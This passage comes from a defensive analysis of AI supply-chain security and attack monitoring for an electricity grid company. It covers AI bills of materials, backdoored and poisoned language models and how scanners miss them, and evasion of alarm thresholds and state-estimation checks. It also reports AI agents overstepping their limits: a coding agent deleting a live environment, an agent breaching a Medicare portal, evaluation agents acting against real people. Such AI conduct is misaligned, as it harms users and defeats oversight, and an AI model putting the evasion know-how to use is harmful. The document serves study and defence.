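| GridLM, the hosted model | Wrong if the vendor has changed the model | Only if the vendor reports it |
| OpenBase and the incident reports | Correct if GridLM is unchanged | Only if the vendor reports it |
| Retrieval documents | Wrong, probably since the first day | Yes, from a new hash |
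| Document search library | Correct unless somebody has updated it | Yes, if it runs on the company's machines |
| Document portal and PHP | Wrong if somebody has installed the October fix | Yes, with a scan |
| Ticket system connection | Wrong if the supplier has changed the service, or an administrator its permissions | Partly |
| Grid data connection | Correct unless the company has changed it | Yes |
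| Security notices | The link is the same, with new notices behind it | Yes |

Only the retrieval documents are certain to be out of date. The company worries more about the entry for GridLM, because it could be wrong without any sign of an error, and the entries for OpenBase and the incident reports depend on it.

The PHP entry could instead cause a false alarm. If an administrator replaced PHP by hand during the emergency, the vendor's list would still show version 8.3.31, and the next search would report a flaw that the company had already fixed.

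### How useful is a partial list?

Proponents of SBOMs have never promised perfect lists, and the 2021 US minimum elements provided for "known unknowns" and the "accommodation of mistakes", as *Substation Bill of Materials* (2025), a paper on digital electricity substations, notes. They respond to the accuracy studies by arguing that a partial list still shortens the search for vulnerable software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that during Log4Shell, the flawed library was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Even a list of some of the affected products would have helped an operator that had no records.

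A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an operator has 300 products, and 30 contain a newly announced flaw. Its lists are about as good as those from the best Python generator in the Bhuiyan study, so they include two thirds of the real packages, and 44% of their entries are right. A search flags 45 products, of which 20 are affected. Without lists, staff who checked products in random order would have to examine about 200 to find the same 20. (The study's rates are averages over many packages, so the result for any one library could be better or worse.)

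But ten affected products remain among the 255 that the search did not flag, and staff can't safely stop there because nothing distinguishes those ten from the rest. If the lists for 50 of the 255 carried a warning that they were incomplete, and all ten missed products were among those 50, staff could check 95 products in total and leave 205 alone. An operator in a hurry may therefore benefit more from accurate warnings about gaps than from lists that are a few percentage points more complete.

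A test of these lists should therefore measure the gaps they don't label. A regulator could choose a hundred products that infrastructure operators already use and have engineers establish their contents from the vendors' build records. After the next serious flaw is found, it could search the supplied lists and count the affected products that the search missed and whose lists marked no gap. For AI components, it would also need to compare each list with the running system 30 days later and count the changes for which no new list had arrived. If unlabelled misses were very rare, operators could use the lists to rule products out, but if they were anywhere near a third of affected products, operators could use the lists only to decide where to look first. Nobody seems to have published such a test for industrial products, with or without AI.

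## Can a bill of materials reveal a tampered or unsafe model?

If the vendor closed all these gaps and kept the grid assistant's bill of materials complete and correct, the grid company would know exactly which model it was using. The company might still not know whether the model was safe, depending on what had gone wrong.

| Problem | Does a perfect list reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A listed part has a published flaw | Yes, by lookup |
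| Somebody altered a file after its release | Yes, if the company checks the file against a hash or signature |
| An attacker corrupted the product before the supplier signed it | No |
| The model learned harmful behaviour in training | No |

If an attacker corrupts the build or the training, every entry in the list can still be true.

### Flaws with no faulty version

The search for PHP worked because the flaws had a name, a set of affected versions and a fix. Flaws in models often have none of these. Security teams rely on three public systems: CVE gives each published flaw an identifier, CWE sorts flaws by type, and CVSS scores their severity out of ten. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) argue in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* that these systems suit static errors in code, whereas a model's flaws may come from its training data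 or from how it learned.

For example, every current language model is open to prompt injection to some degree, so a database entry for it would keep matching every assistant the company owns. The vendor might never be able to honestly mark it "fixed" in a VEX statement, since there may never be a complete fix.

A poisoned model fits the databases better because it has a name and version to search for, but the vendor probably couldn't issue a patch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a research programme on backdoors by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. The researchers call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can weaken a backdoor but can't be certain that it has gone.

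Fazelnia and colleagues propose a separate database for AI flaws, linked to AI SBOMs, but their sample entry fits the format awkwardly. It describes an attack on Google and Amazon prediction services that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. The version field contains only a year, 2017. The suggested remedies are to reveal less in each answer or to add noise during training, so customers have no new version to install. Fazelnia and colleagues also want severity scores recalculated as a model changes, but say this needs more research.

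Existing databases of AI flaws are small. The AI Vulnerability Database had 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). One reason may be that people disagree about what belongs in them. In *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (February 2024), the security company Trail of Bits complained that the proposed databases had no strong definition of an AI vulnerability. Vendors also differ on what counts as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' policies on reporting flaws, found seven that rejected some reports because the "attack" was only expected model behaviour. The policies were much more likely to accept reports of data poisoning. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, notes that one flaw may affect many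 companies' systems, which makes disclosure harder to coordinate.

### What a hash and a signature prove

If an attacker breaks into the server from which the vendor downloads OpenBase and replaces the file, the hash of the vendor's copy will differ from the one in the laboratory's list, unless the attacker also changes the list. The attacker could do that if the laboratory kept the list on the same server.

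A digital signature can reveal that a file has been altered. The laboratory computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, a secret number that it stores separately. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the private key can't sign an altered file. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the key signed this exact file, but not that the file is safe, that the signer inspected it, or that nobody has stolen the key.

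The grid company could also sign its switching procedures when staff upload them to the document portal. It would then notice if an intruder edited a stored procedure directly. But if the intruder logged in as an engineer and uploaded a false procedure, the portal would sign that too.

### Corruption before the signature

In the best-known case of a supplier signing corrupted software, attackers broke into the systems of SolarWinds, an American company, and added malicious code to updates for its network management product, Orion, while the company was building them. SolarWinds signed the updates and distributed them as usual. Thousands of customers installed them before anyone discovered the attack in December 2020.

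A perfect SBOM from SolarWinds would have listed the altered component under its usual name and version. The hash would have matched, because SolarWinds would have computed it from the altered file. The SBOM would have helped only after the tampering was discovered, when customers needed to find the affected versions.

One defence is for a separate team to rebuild the product from the same source code on different machines and compare the hashes. A difference may mean that somebody interfered with one of the builds. Models are harder to check this way because training involves random choices, so two untampered runs often produce slightly different weights. Retraining OpenBase would cost about as much as training it the first time. An auditor could more realistically repeat GridLM's fine-tuning, if the vendor handed over its confidential incident reports and all its settings.

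### A few hundred documents

A model file can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using malware scanners to find such code. A backdoor learned in training is stored in the model's numerical weights, so there is no malicious code for a scanner to find.

An attacker may need to poison surprisingly little of a model's training data to create a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). The test backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

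About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one document in 620,000 if the clean ones were of similar length. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which made large models look impractical to poison.

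An AI SBOM for such a model could correctly give the name, date and hash of the web crawl it was trained on. The hash would match because the poisoned documents would be part of that crawl, and a supplier that doesn't know about them can't list them. Trail of Bits also describes how an attacker might influence a model by controlling the order of its training data, which a list of datasets wouldn't capture.

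The study covers only simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors survive the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model change languages. Giving unsafe but plausible switching advice is more complex than producing gibberish and might take more documents to teach, but Souly and colleagues leave that question open.

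### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Inspecting the finished model instead of its ingredients has limits, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application.

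The theorem has two versions. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, so it can't feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original would disagree. This holds for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

In the second version, the bank has the complete model and the training data, but no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. The proof of this stronger version covers only simple types of model, such as a network with a single hidden layer.

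Both versions assume that the attacker runs the training and that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Researchers have since extended the stronger version to some language models, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes those constructions as far from practical.

An outsider who adds documents to a web crawl has less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned examples, no secret key can protect it. This covers most of the backdoors researchers have studied in language models. If the attacker's training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same procedure and learn to recognise it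 too. A trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn from examples is also too complicated for the attacker's model. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the theory.

The defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a company that has never seen an attack has none. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after an incident. Before an incident, a company with reason to distrust the laboratory that trained a model can't rely on inspection to clear that model.

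### What current scanners find

These theorems are about the worst case, and scanners do find many of the backdoors that researchers plant as tests. The TrojAI programme settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it, which is quick but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, which is slower but was probably more successful.

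In one TrojAI test, the four best detectors perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. An unreliable backdoor can still be dangerous because an attacker may be able to try the trigger many times.

The detectors also flagged clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and warn that attackers could exploit some of them. A grid operator may therefore find such flags useful even when nobody has tampered with the model.

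Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text. It then picks out recurring phrases, ranks them by their effect on the model's internal activity, and adds the best candidates to ordinary questions to see whether the answers change sharply. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that made a model produce a fixed sentence, and five of the six that made a model write insecure code.

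The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. It also needs the model's files, so the vendor could use it on GridLM but the grid company couldn't.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. A backdoor set to activate in a grid emergency would have this kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a simplified test of the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by a topic, in which only one of 512 outputs was related to that topic. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered meaning-based triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

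An accurate AI SBOM could at least make some scans easier. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a scan that compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. A script writes a one-page summary of the words that the fine-tuning affected most, and a language model reads it along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

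An auditor would know from the lineage entry to compare GridLM with OpenBase, and could take part of the description from the entry on intended use. But the auditor shouldn't simply copy the supplier's description, because when Bulut changed the description to permit what the backdoor did, the language model flagged only one of the 47.

If one fine-tuned model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan with these error rates would flag about 26 clean models for every backdoor it caught. Checking them all would be a lot of work for a public site with thousands of models. An operator that received ten updates a year would have a false alarm only about once every five years, and could investigate it.

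However, the results come from a small model with 270 million parameters, and the scan missed all 48 backdoors in adapters, the small add-on files that many developers use to customise a model. Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

Other scans of this type have wrongly flagged clean models. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in the study but also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with an unusual setting. A correction removed both errors, and an auditor with a full record of the training settings would know to watch for them. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified four of five backdoored models but marked all 17 clean ones "suspicious", so an operator couldn't use it to approve a model.

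### Signed claims about a model's history

Some researchers want suppliers to list a model's parts and provide evidence of how they made it. This evidence can be an attestation, a signed claim such as "these weights came from this training program and these datasets".

In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose a Trusted AI Bill of Materials in which the supplier signs the hashes of each dataset and the training code. After training, the supplier signs the hashes of the weights and settings, with links back to that data and code. It does the same for the program that runs the model. A customer can follow the links from the finished product back to the data, checking each signature. Safronov and colleagues say that CycloneDX and SPDX files can include many of the same facts but don't tie a model to its data cryptographically.

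For the grid assistant, the links would run from GridLM's weights to OpenBase and the incident reports. If somebody swapped the reports after the vendor signed them but before training, the hashes would no longer match. If the reports already contained false entries when the vendor signed them, every check would pass. Safronov and colleagues list detecting data poisoning as one of TAIBOM's uses, but the signatures can detect only changes made after signing.

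They warn that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure", since the scheme depends on honest data providers and signers. They also have no procedure yet for withdrawing a claim. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, somebody would have to cancel the claims about every model that depended on it. The links would help find those models, though, so the scheme could be more useful for cleaning up after poisoning than for discovering it.

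Very large datasets are another difficulty, and Safronov and colleagues suggest that suppliers could sign samples instead of all the data. Suppose an attacker later alters 250 documents, each in a different block of data, without knowing which blocks the supplier signed. If the supplier signed a random 1% of the blocks, the chance that a check finds at least one altered document is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If it signed only 0.1%, the chance falls to 22%.

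Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger kind of evidence, a mathematical proof that the supplier ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The customer would also need some assurance that the supplier's random choices were random. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training. The approach suits a customer who only rents computing power, but the grid company is also paying for the vendor's expertise and has no agreed procedure to check.

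Suppliers could also attach signed test results. If an independent laboratory signed them, the grid company would know that the results applied to this exact version of GridLM and that the vendor hadn't invented them. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated testing team or a certification body examine models before anyone uses them in critical systems. The tests would probably be better at finding ordinary weaknesses than backdoors, because the testers wouldn't know what triggers a backdoor.

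### Do the lists help attackers?

A list with this much detail could also help an attacker. Jamil Jaffer, founder of the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school, told a US House hearing in November 2023 that an SBOM "gives our adversaries information about what to go after", according to ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'*. Chris Hughes, a security adviser and CISA fellow, acknowledged some truth in this but replied that attackers already "seem to be doing just fine".

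Attackers may be doing fine without lists, but lists could still help them do better. A stronger reply is that attackers can already analyse the product, since anyone who buys a controller can unpack its firmware and search for known libraries with the same tools that defenders use. A list also saves the operator more work than the attacker, because the operator has to find every vulnerable product and the attacker needs only one.

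This reply is convincing for products anyone can buy, but less so for the grid assistant, because an attacker can't take apart a model on the vendor's servers or see the grid company's internal connections from outside. The company's AI SBOM would show that staff upload manuals through the document portal, that the assistant searches those manuals before answering, and that it can write to the ticket system. Without it, an intruder would have to discover this after breaking in, and might set off an alarm while doing so.

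The grid company can reduce this danger without giving up the list. The vendor could share the general AI SBOM only with customers, and the grid company could keep the details of its own connections in a separate file. The company would have to protect its collection of SBOMs as carefully as its network diagrams, because a thief who copied the collection would learn what is in every product the company runs.

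## Do attacks and AI failures leave signs that stage-based monitoring catches?

Kill-chain monitoring can work only if an intruder exploring a grid company's network leaves traces and somebody connects them before the attack's last step. Intrusions at energy companies in the United States and Poland show that intruders usually leave traces, but the companies rarely understood them in time.

### Ten months at Littleton

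Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments is a public utility that serves two towns in Massachusetts. One Friday in November 2023, the utility's Nick Lawler took a call from someone who claimed to be from the FBI and asked him to click on a link. The call sounded like a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, but federal agents arrived the following Monday. Littleton was one of about 200 infrastructure organisations that a hacking group called Volt Typhoon had broken into. US officials say the group works for the Chinese government, which denies involvement.

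| Stage | What happened | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The intruders got in through a firewall with a missing patch, in or before February 2023 | Nobody noticed at the time |
| Persistence | They stayed for about ten months | The FBI, by November |
| Lateral movement | They moved between machines with ordinary file sharing and remote desktop | The utility's monitoring supplier, after the FBI's call |
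| Theft of data | They looked for operating procedures and data on the grid's layout | Investigators, afterwards |

The dates and the intruders' aims come from The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*, a 2025 news report. Littleton had no monitoring of its industrial network for most of those months, so the case is a poor test of how well monitoring works. Lawler says the utility had installed sensors only a month or two before the call, but Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid*, a case study by the company that supplied the sensors, describes a hurried deployment after the breach came to light. Dragos' analysts then confirmed the movement between machines, but they already knew there was an intruder to find.

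Sensors installed after an intruder has entered can also record the intruder's traffic as normal. Volt Typhoon uses tools already on the victim's machines, and Dragos advises utilities to compare unusual movement with the traffic they expect. If Littleton had established its baseline of expected traffic in the autumn of 2023, that baseline would have included some of Volt Typhoon's traffic.

Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. Miller (2025), in testimony to a US government commission on China, said they were inside the utility's OT systems for over 300 days. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article, the separation between Littleton's networks kept them out of OT. This is hard to reconcile with Lawler's description of a flat network, where anyone with administrator credentials could reach everything. Dragos, which saw the traffic, says only that the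 intruders were "close to the utility's OT". They probably could have reached the equipment, but none of these accounts describes them operating it.

After the intrusion was detected, federal officials left the intruders in place for about another month to observe them and study their methods.

### The large heat plant in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. The attackers had been leaving traces at the heat plant since March.

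| When in 2025 | What the attackers did | What recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| March to May | Logged in by remote desktop and explored machines, many with "scada" in their names | Windows logs and endpoint monitoring |
| Nearly a month after reaching a central server | Probably tried to steal passwords from a machine's memory | Endpoint monitoring, which detected the attempt |
| July | Copied the database of user accounts | Traces on the server |
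| Late in the year | Came in through remote access without a second login factor, and explored again | Firewall and Windows logs; endpoint monitoring spotted one set of tools |
| 29 December | Launched a program that destroys files | Endpoint monitoring, which blocked it |

Endpoint monitoring, software that watches what programs do on each machine, stopped the attack with decoy files that raise an alarm when anything starts to change them. The destructive program was already running on more than 100 machines, and antivirus software had missed it. The attackers tried a slightly altered version the same day, which also failed.

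Monitoring succeeded here, but not because it linked stages, since the decoy files would have worked just as well if nobody had recorded anything since March. The earlier detections could have given the plant months of warning, but CERT Polska does not say whether anyone acted on them.

The activity in the spring and in late 2025 would have been difficult to link. Even CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers were behind both, and a monitoring system that groups alarms within a week or a month would have treated them as unrelated. The attackers worked mostly in business hours in the first half of the year, and later reached other machines through the same intermediate computers as the staff. They also added a firewall rule whose name resembled that of an institution already in the settings, and switched off logging for that rule.

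### The small heat plant that blamed a contractor

The same morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the plant assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the investigation, which took more than three months.

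The attackers started at a wind farm. From there they entered a private cellular network, a mobile-data service reserved for a grid operator's own devices. The network also connected to a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password.

| Date in December | What the attackers did | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several days | Logged in to a cellular router | The wind farm, in the router's memory |
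| From the 18th | Scanned the private network and took over the plant's controller | The mobile operator |
| 21st, a Sunday | Scanned the plant's internal network | The heat plant |
| 22nd | Tried to log in to two machines by remote desktop | The heat plant |
| 25th | Connected to three Siemens controllers | The heat plant |
| 29th | Stopped the controllers and locked staff out of them | The heat plant, where the turbine stopped |

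Nobody had the whole sequence of events. The private network was the only connection between the wind farm and the heat plant, so neither had a reason to ask the other for logs.

But the heat plant could have detected the attack without seeing the whole sequence. The controller normally communicated with the grid operator, and on a Sunday it began trying to connect to machines all over the plant. An alarm for that would have needed only a short list of the controller's normal connections, and staff would have had eight days to respond. CERT Polska now recommends this kind of monitoring. It is much easier at the heat plant than at the large plant because a controller, unlike an administrator, has almost no legitimate reason to log in to a new machine.

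The evidence of the attack was nearly lost. Plant staff began restoring equipment at about 7.30 a.m., while the attackers were still active. The staff kept the outage short by resetting the controllers, but this erased the controllers' logs. The attackers also reset the devices at the wind farm and wrecked the controller they had used to get in. Investigators could reconstruct the attackers' route only because one router ran old software that kept its event log through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. A plant that wants to learn from an attack has to copy its logs to another machine as they are recorded.

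AI played at most a small part in these attacks. At a manufacturing company that the same attackers hit that day, CERT Polska found a file-destroying script with a section that a language model had probably written. The section was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting whole files.

### How far AI attackers get

AI models have become much better at attacks since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. Taking over "The Last Ones", a small company network, requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial site. AISI reported in May 2026 that a model had completed it for the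 first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the latest range, "Zero Energy", as a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Range and date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Finished 6 of 10 |
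| The Last Ones, May 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | The newer Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished none |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run |

The two earlier ranges had no defenders, and the models started with access to the network. Zero Energy is a harder test, and it leaves operators much less reason to take comfort from those conditions. However, AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an attacker with an ordinary account might achieve less. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

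Booz Allen, a consultancy, ran a more directly relevant test in its own industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, the models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

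Planning an attack is a separate skill, and models' results on it vary more. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Frenos didn't name the models, and nobody carried out the plans. Frenos and Booz Allen both work in security, so they benefit if utilities are worried, but AISI has no such interest and its results point the same way.

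### Fast attacks and quiet ones

Sixteen minutes is less than the 20 minutes the grid company took to suspend its assistant in the earlier invented example. Probably only an automatic block or a limit already in place would act in time against an attack that fast.

Human attackers can also move quickly between stages. In Poland, they apparently got from the private network into the small heat plant on the same day, 18 December. They then spent a week and a half exploring and deciding when to act. That period gave the plant its best chance of noticing them, and it is also the part of the attack that AI could shorten most.

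Speed can also make an attacker easier to detect. Suppose an agent has to make 10,000 connection attempts to map a network. If it finishes in 16 minutes, it makes about ten attempts a second, and an alarm set at 100 a minute would go off within ten seconds. Spread over 11 days, the same attempts come about 95 seconds apart and never reach the threshold. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disrupt sensitive equipment in an industrial network even when the attack fails, so operators may also notice the fast version from the disruption it causes.

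However, an AI agent can also attack slowly. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". Paul Shaver of Armadin, another security company, said agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. An attacker can therefore move fast to limit the defender's time to respond, or move slowly to leave fewer signs. A slow-moving agent with a stolen password would look much like Volt Typhoon, but one attacker could run hundreds of such agents at once.

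There is little evidence from real attacks on which is more common. In *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, a security professional said in an interview that defenders don't usually record whether an attack involved AI because they are busy trying to stop it. In that person's experience, the individual steps of AI-driven attacks had not yet looked noticeably different from those of human attacks.

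### Harm with nobody breaking in

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reportedly chose to delete and rebuild a whole environment to make a routine change. This caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues, relying on The Guardian's report, use the case to show how an agent can do damage without triggering standard security alarms.

Amazon disputed that interpretation in a public statement in February 2026. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It also said the outage affected, in one region, one service that reports customers' costs. Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, but its explanation is plausible and doesn't contradict the claim that the agent made the change.

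Who is right hardly matters for monitoring. The agent had permission to do what it did, so there was no break-in, stolen password or suspicious movement between machines to detect. The only sign was a destructive command, and by then the damage had begun. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which is a form of bounded deployment.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a 2026 article in Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". No person seems to have set out to attack Medicare, but from the portal's side the agent was an outside intruder with no right to access the system. Ordinary monitoring of the portal could in principle have caught it, regardless of why the agent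 entered. For OpenAI, however, this was an incident without an attacker, and the Australian government heard about it only months later.

The owner of an agent can sometimes notice such behaviour first. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which agents with access to the open internet acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This ordinary monitoring worked without anyone knowing what the agents were trying to achieve.

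The same check would miss bad advice that the grid assistant gave because of an outdated grid note, because no data would leave and every login would be legitimate.

### Watching behaviour instead of stages

Bollinger and colleagues compare three frameworks that security analysts use to study attackers: MITRE ATT&CK, the kill chain, and the Diamond Model, which describes an incident by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. They judge that the kill chain applies least well to AI systems acting outside human control, because it assumes a sequence of steps that such a system may not follow. An agent that already works inside an organisation can skip reconnaissance and initial access.

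The study draws on 14 expert interviews, but this ranking is mainly its authors' judgement. One interviewee shared their doubts about the kill chain because AI behaviour may be "scattered". Nobody tested the frameworks against real incidents. Still, the AWS case fits the argument well. The kill chain remains a reasonable guide to how people attack AI components, since attackers still have to get into the system.

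As an alternative, the study proposes three kinds of behavioural sign, which it discussed with three of the experts:

| Sign | Example | How reliable the study considers it |
|---|---|---|
| Output out of proportion to the task | An agent asked to correct one record rewrites the whole database | High |
| Strange decisions over a whole task | An agent submits invented research to a software project | Medium |
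| Inhuman timing | Work continues for 56 hours without a break | Low, because an agent can imitate human hours |

The signs are untested, and they are partly meant to distinguish an AI from a person, which the grid company doesn't need to do with its own assistant. Working all night, for example, is normal for the assistant. Comparing the assistant's output with its task is more useful. If a planner asks it to update one maintenance ticket and it starts editing 300, a simple rule could stop it at the fifth. But this comparison could miss a dangerous switching recommendation, which may be a single sentence of the length the operator expected.

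The study also recommends comparing an AI system's explanations with the record of its actions. The company could automatically check whether the assistant had opened the current grid layout before claiming to have used it for its advice. That would catch some invented justifications, but not advice that accurately follows a false document.

A security engineer interviewed for the study said of years of attempts to detect unusual behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Rules that people wrote for known threats had worked better. This is a reason for caution about alarms for unusual behaviour in general. The two approaches suit different problems, because people can't write rules for failures they haven't imagined, but an operator with little money should probably start with the rules.

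Bollinger and colleagues also suggest watching whether staff come to rely too heavily on an agent. A control room could record how long operators take to accept the agent's advice and how often they reject it. If the typical time to accept fell from two minutes to ten seconds over a year, the company would have a warning before any harm occurred, even with no intruder or faulty model.

### Watching the process

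A plant's equipment obeys physical laws, whatever is happening on the network. Operators can use those laws to predict each reading and raise an alarm when the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values, is too large.

If 50 litres a second flow into a water tank with a floor area of 10 square metres and 30 flow out, the level should rise by 12 centimetres a minute. If the level sensor shows no change for ten minutes, its reading is 1.2 metres below the predicted level. The sensor may have failed, a pipe may have burst, or an intruder may be sending false readings while the tank overflows. An alarm triggered by the gap between the reading and the prediction works in all of these cases because it doesn't depend on the cause.

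This makes physical monitoring a good match for AI components. If a model predicts generator temperatures, staff can compare its predictions with the temperatures that follow, and a growing error reveals drift as well as tampering. At the small Polish plant, the first useful sign was that the turbine stopped. Staff saw this and began repairs long before anyone understood the network logs, and the heating stayed on even though they were wrong about the cause.

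In the same case, the attackers explored for 11 days without changing anything physical, so measurements of the physical process could not have detected them. With the grid assistant, the readings would be normal until the operator opened the wrong breaker, and then they would accurately show an overload. Preventing that harm requires a check before the action, such as the simulation that Kekatos and colleagues propose.

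An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can also stay just below it. Suppose the tank's alarm goes off at an error of more than 2 centimetres in any one minute. False readings that drift by 1.9 centimetres a minute would hide a change of 1.14 metres in an hour. A detector that adds up small errors over time would detect this sooner, but it would also add up the errors of a slightly inaccurate sensor.

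### False readings that agree with each other

Grid operators have long had a more thorough version of this check. They collect more measurements than they need, use a model of the network to estimate its condition, and see whether the measurements agree with the estimate. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that an attacker can evade this check completely.

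Suppose one meter measures the power flowing down line A, another measures line B, and a third measures the total. They read 50, 30 and 80 megawatts. If an attacker changes only the total to 90, the readings no longer add up and the check detects the error. If the attacker also changes line A to 60, the readings add up again, so the check passes and the operator believes the lines are carrying 10 megawatts more than they are.

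In the general case, z is the list of measurements, x is the true state of the grid, and H is a matrix that describes how the state determines the measurements. With small errors e,

z = Hx + e

The operator calculates the best estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the residual, the size of z − Hx̂, is too large. Suppose the attacker picks any false change c to the state and adds Hc to the measurements. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is the size of

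(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The alarm can't respond to the attack at any threshold, because the number it watches hasn't changed.

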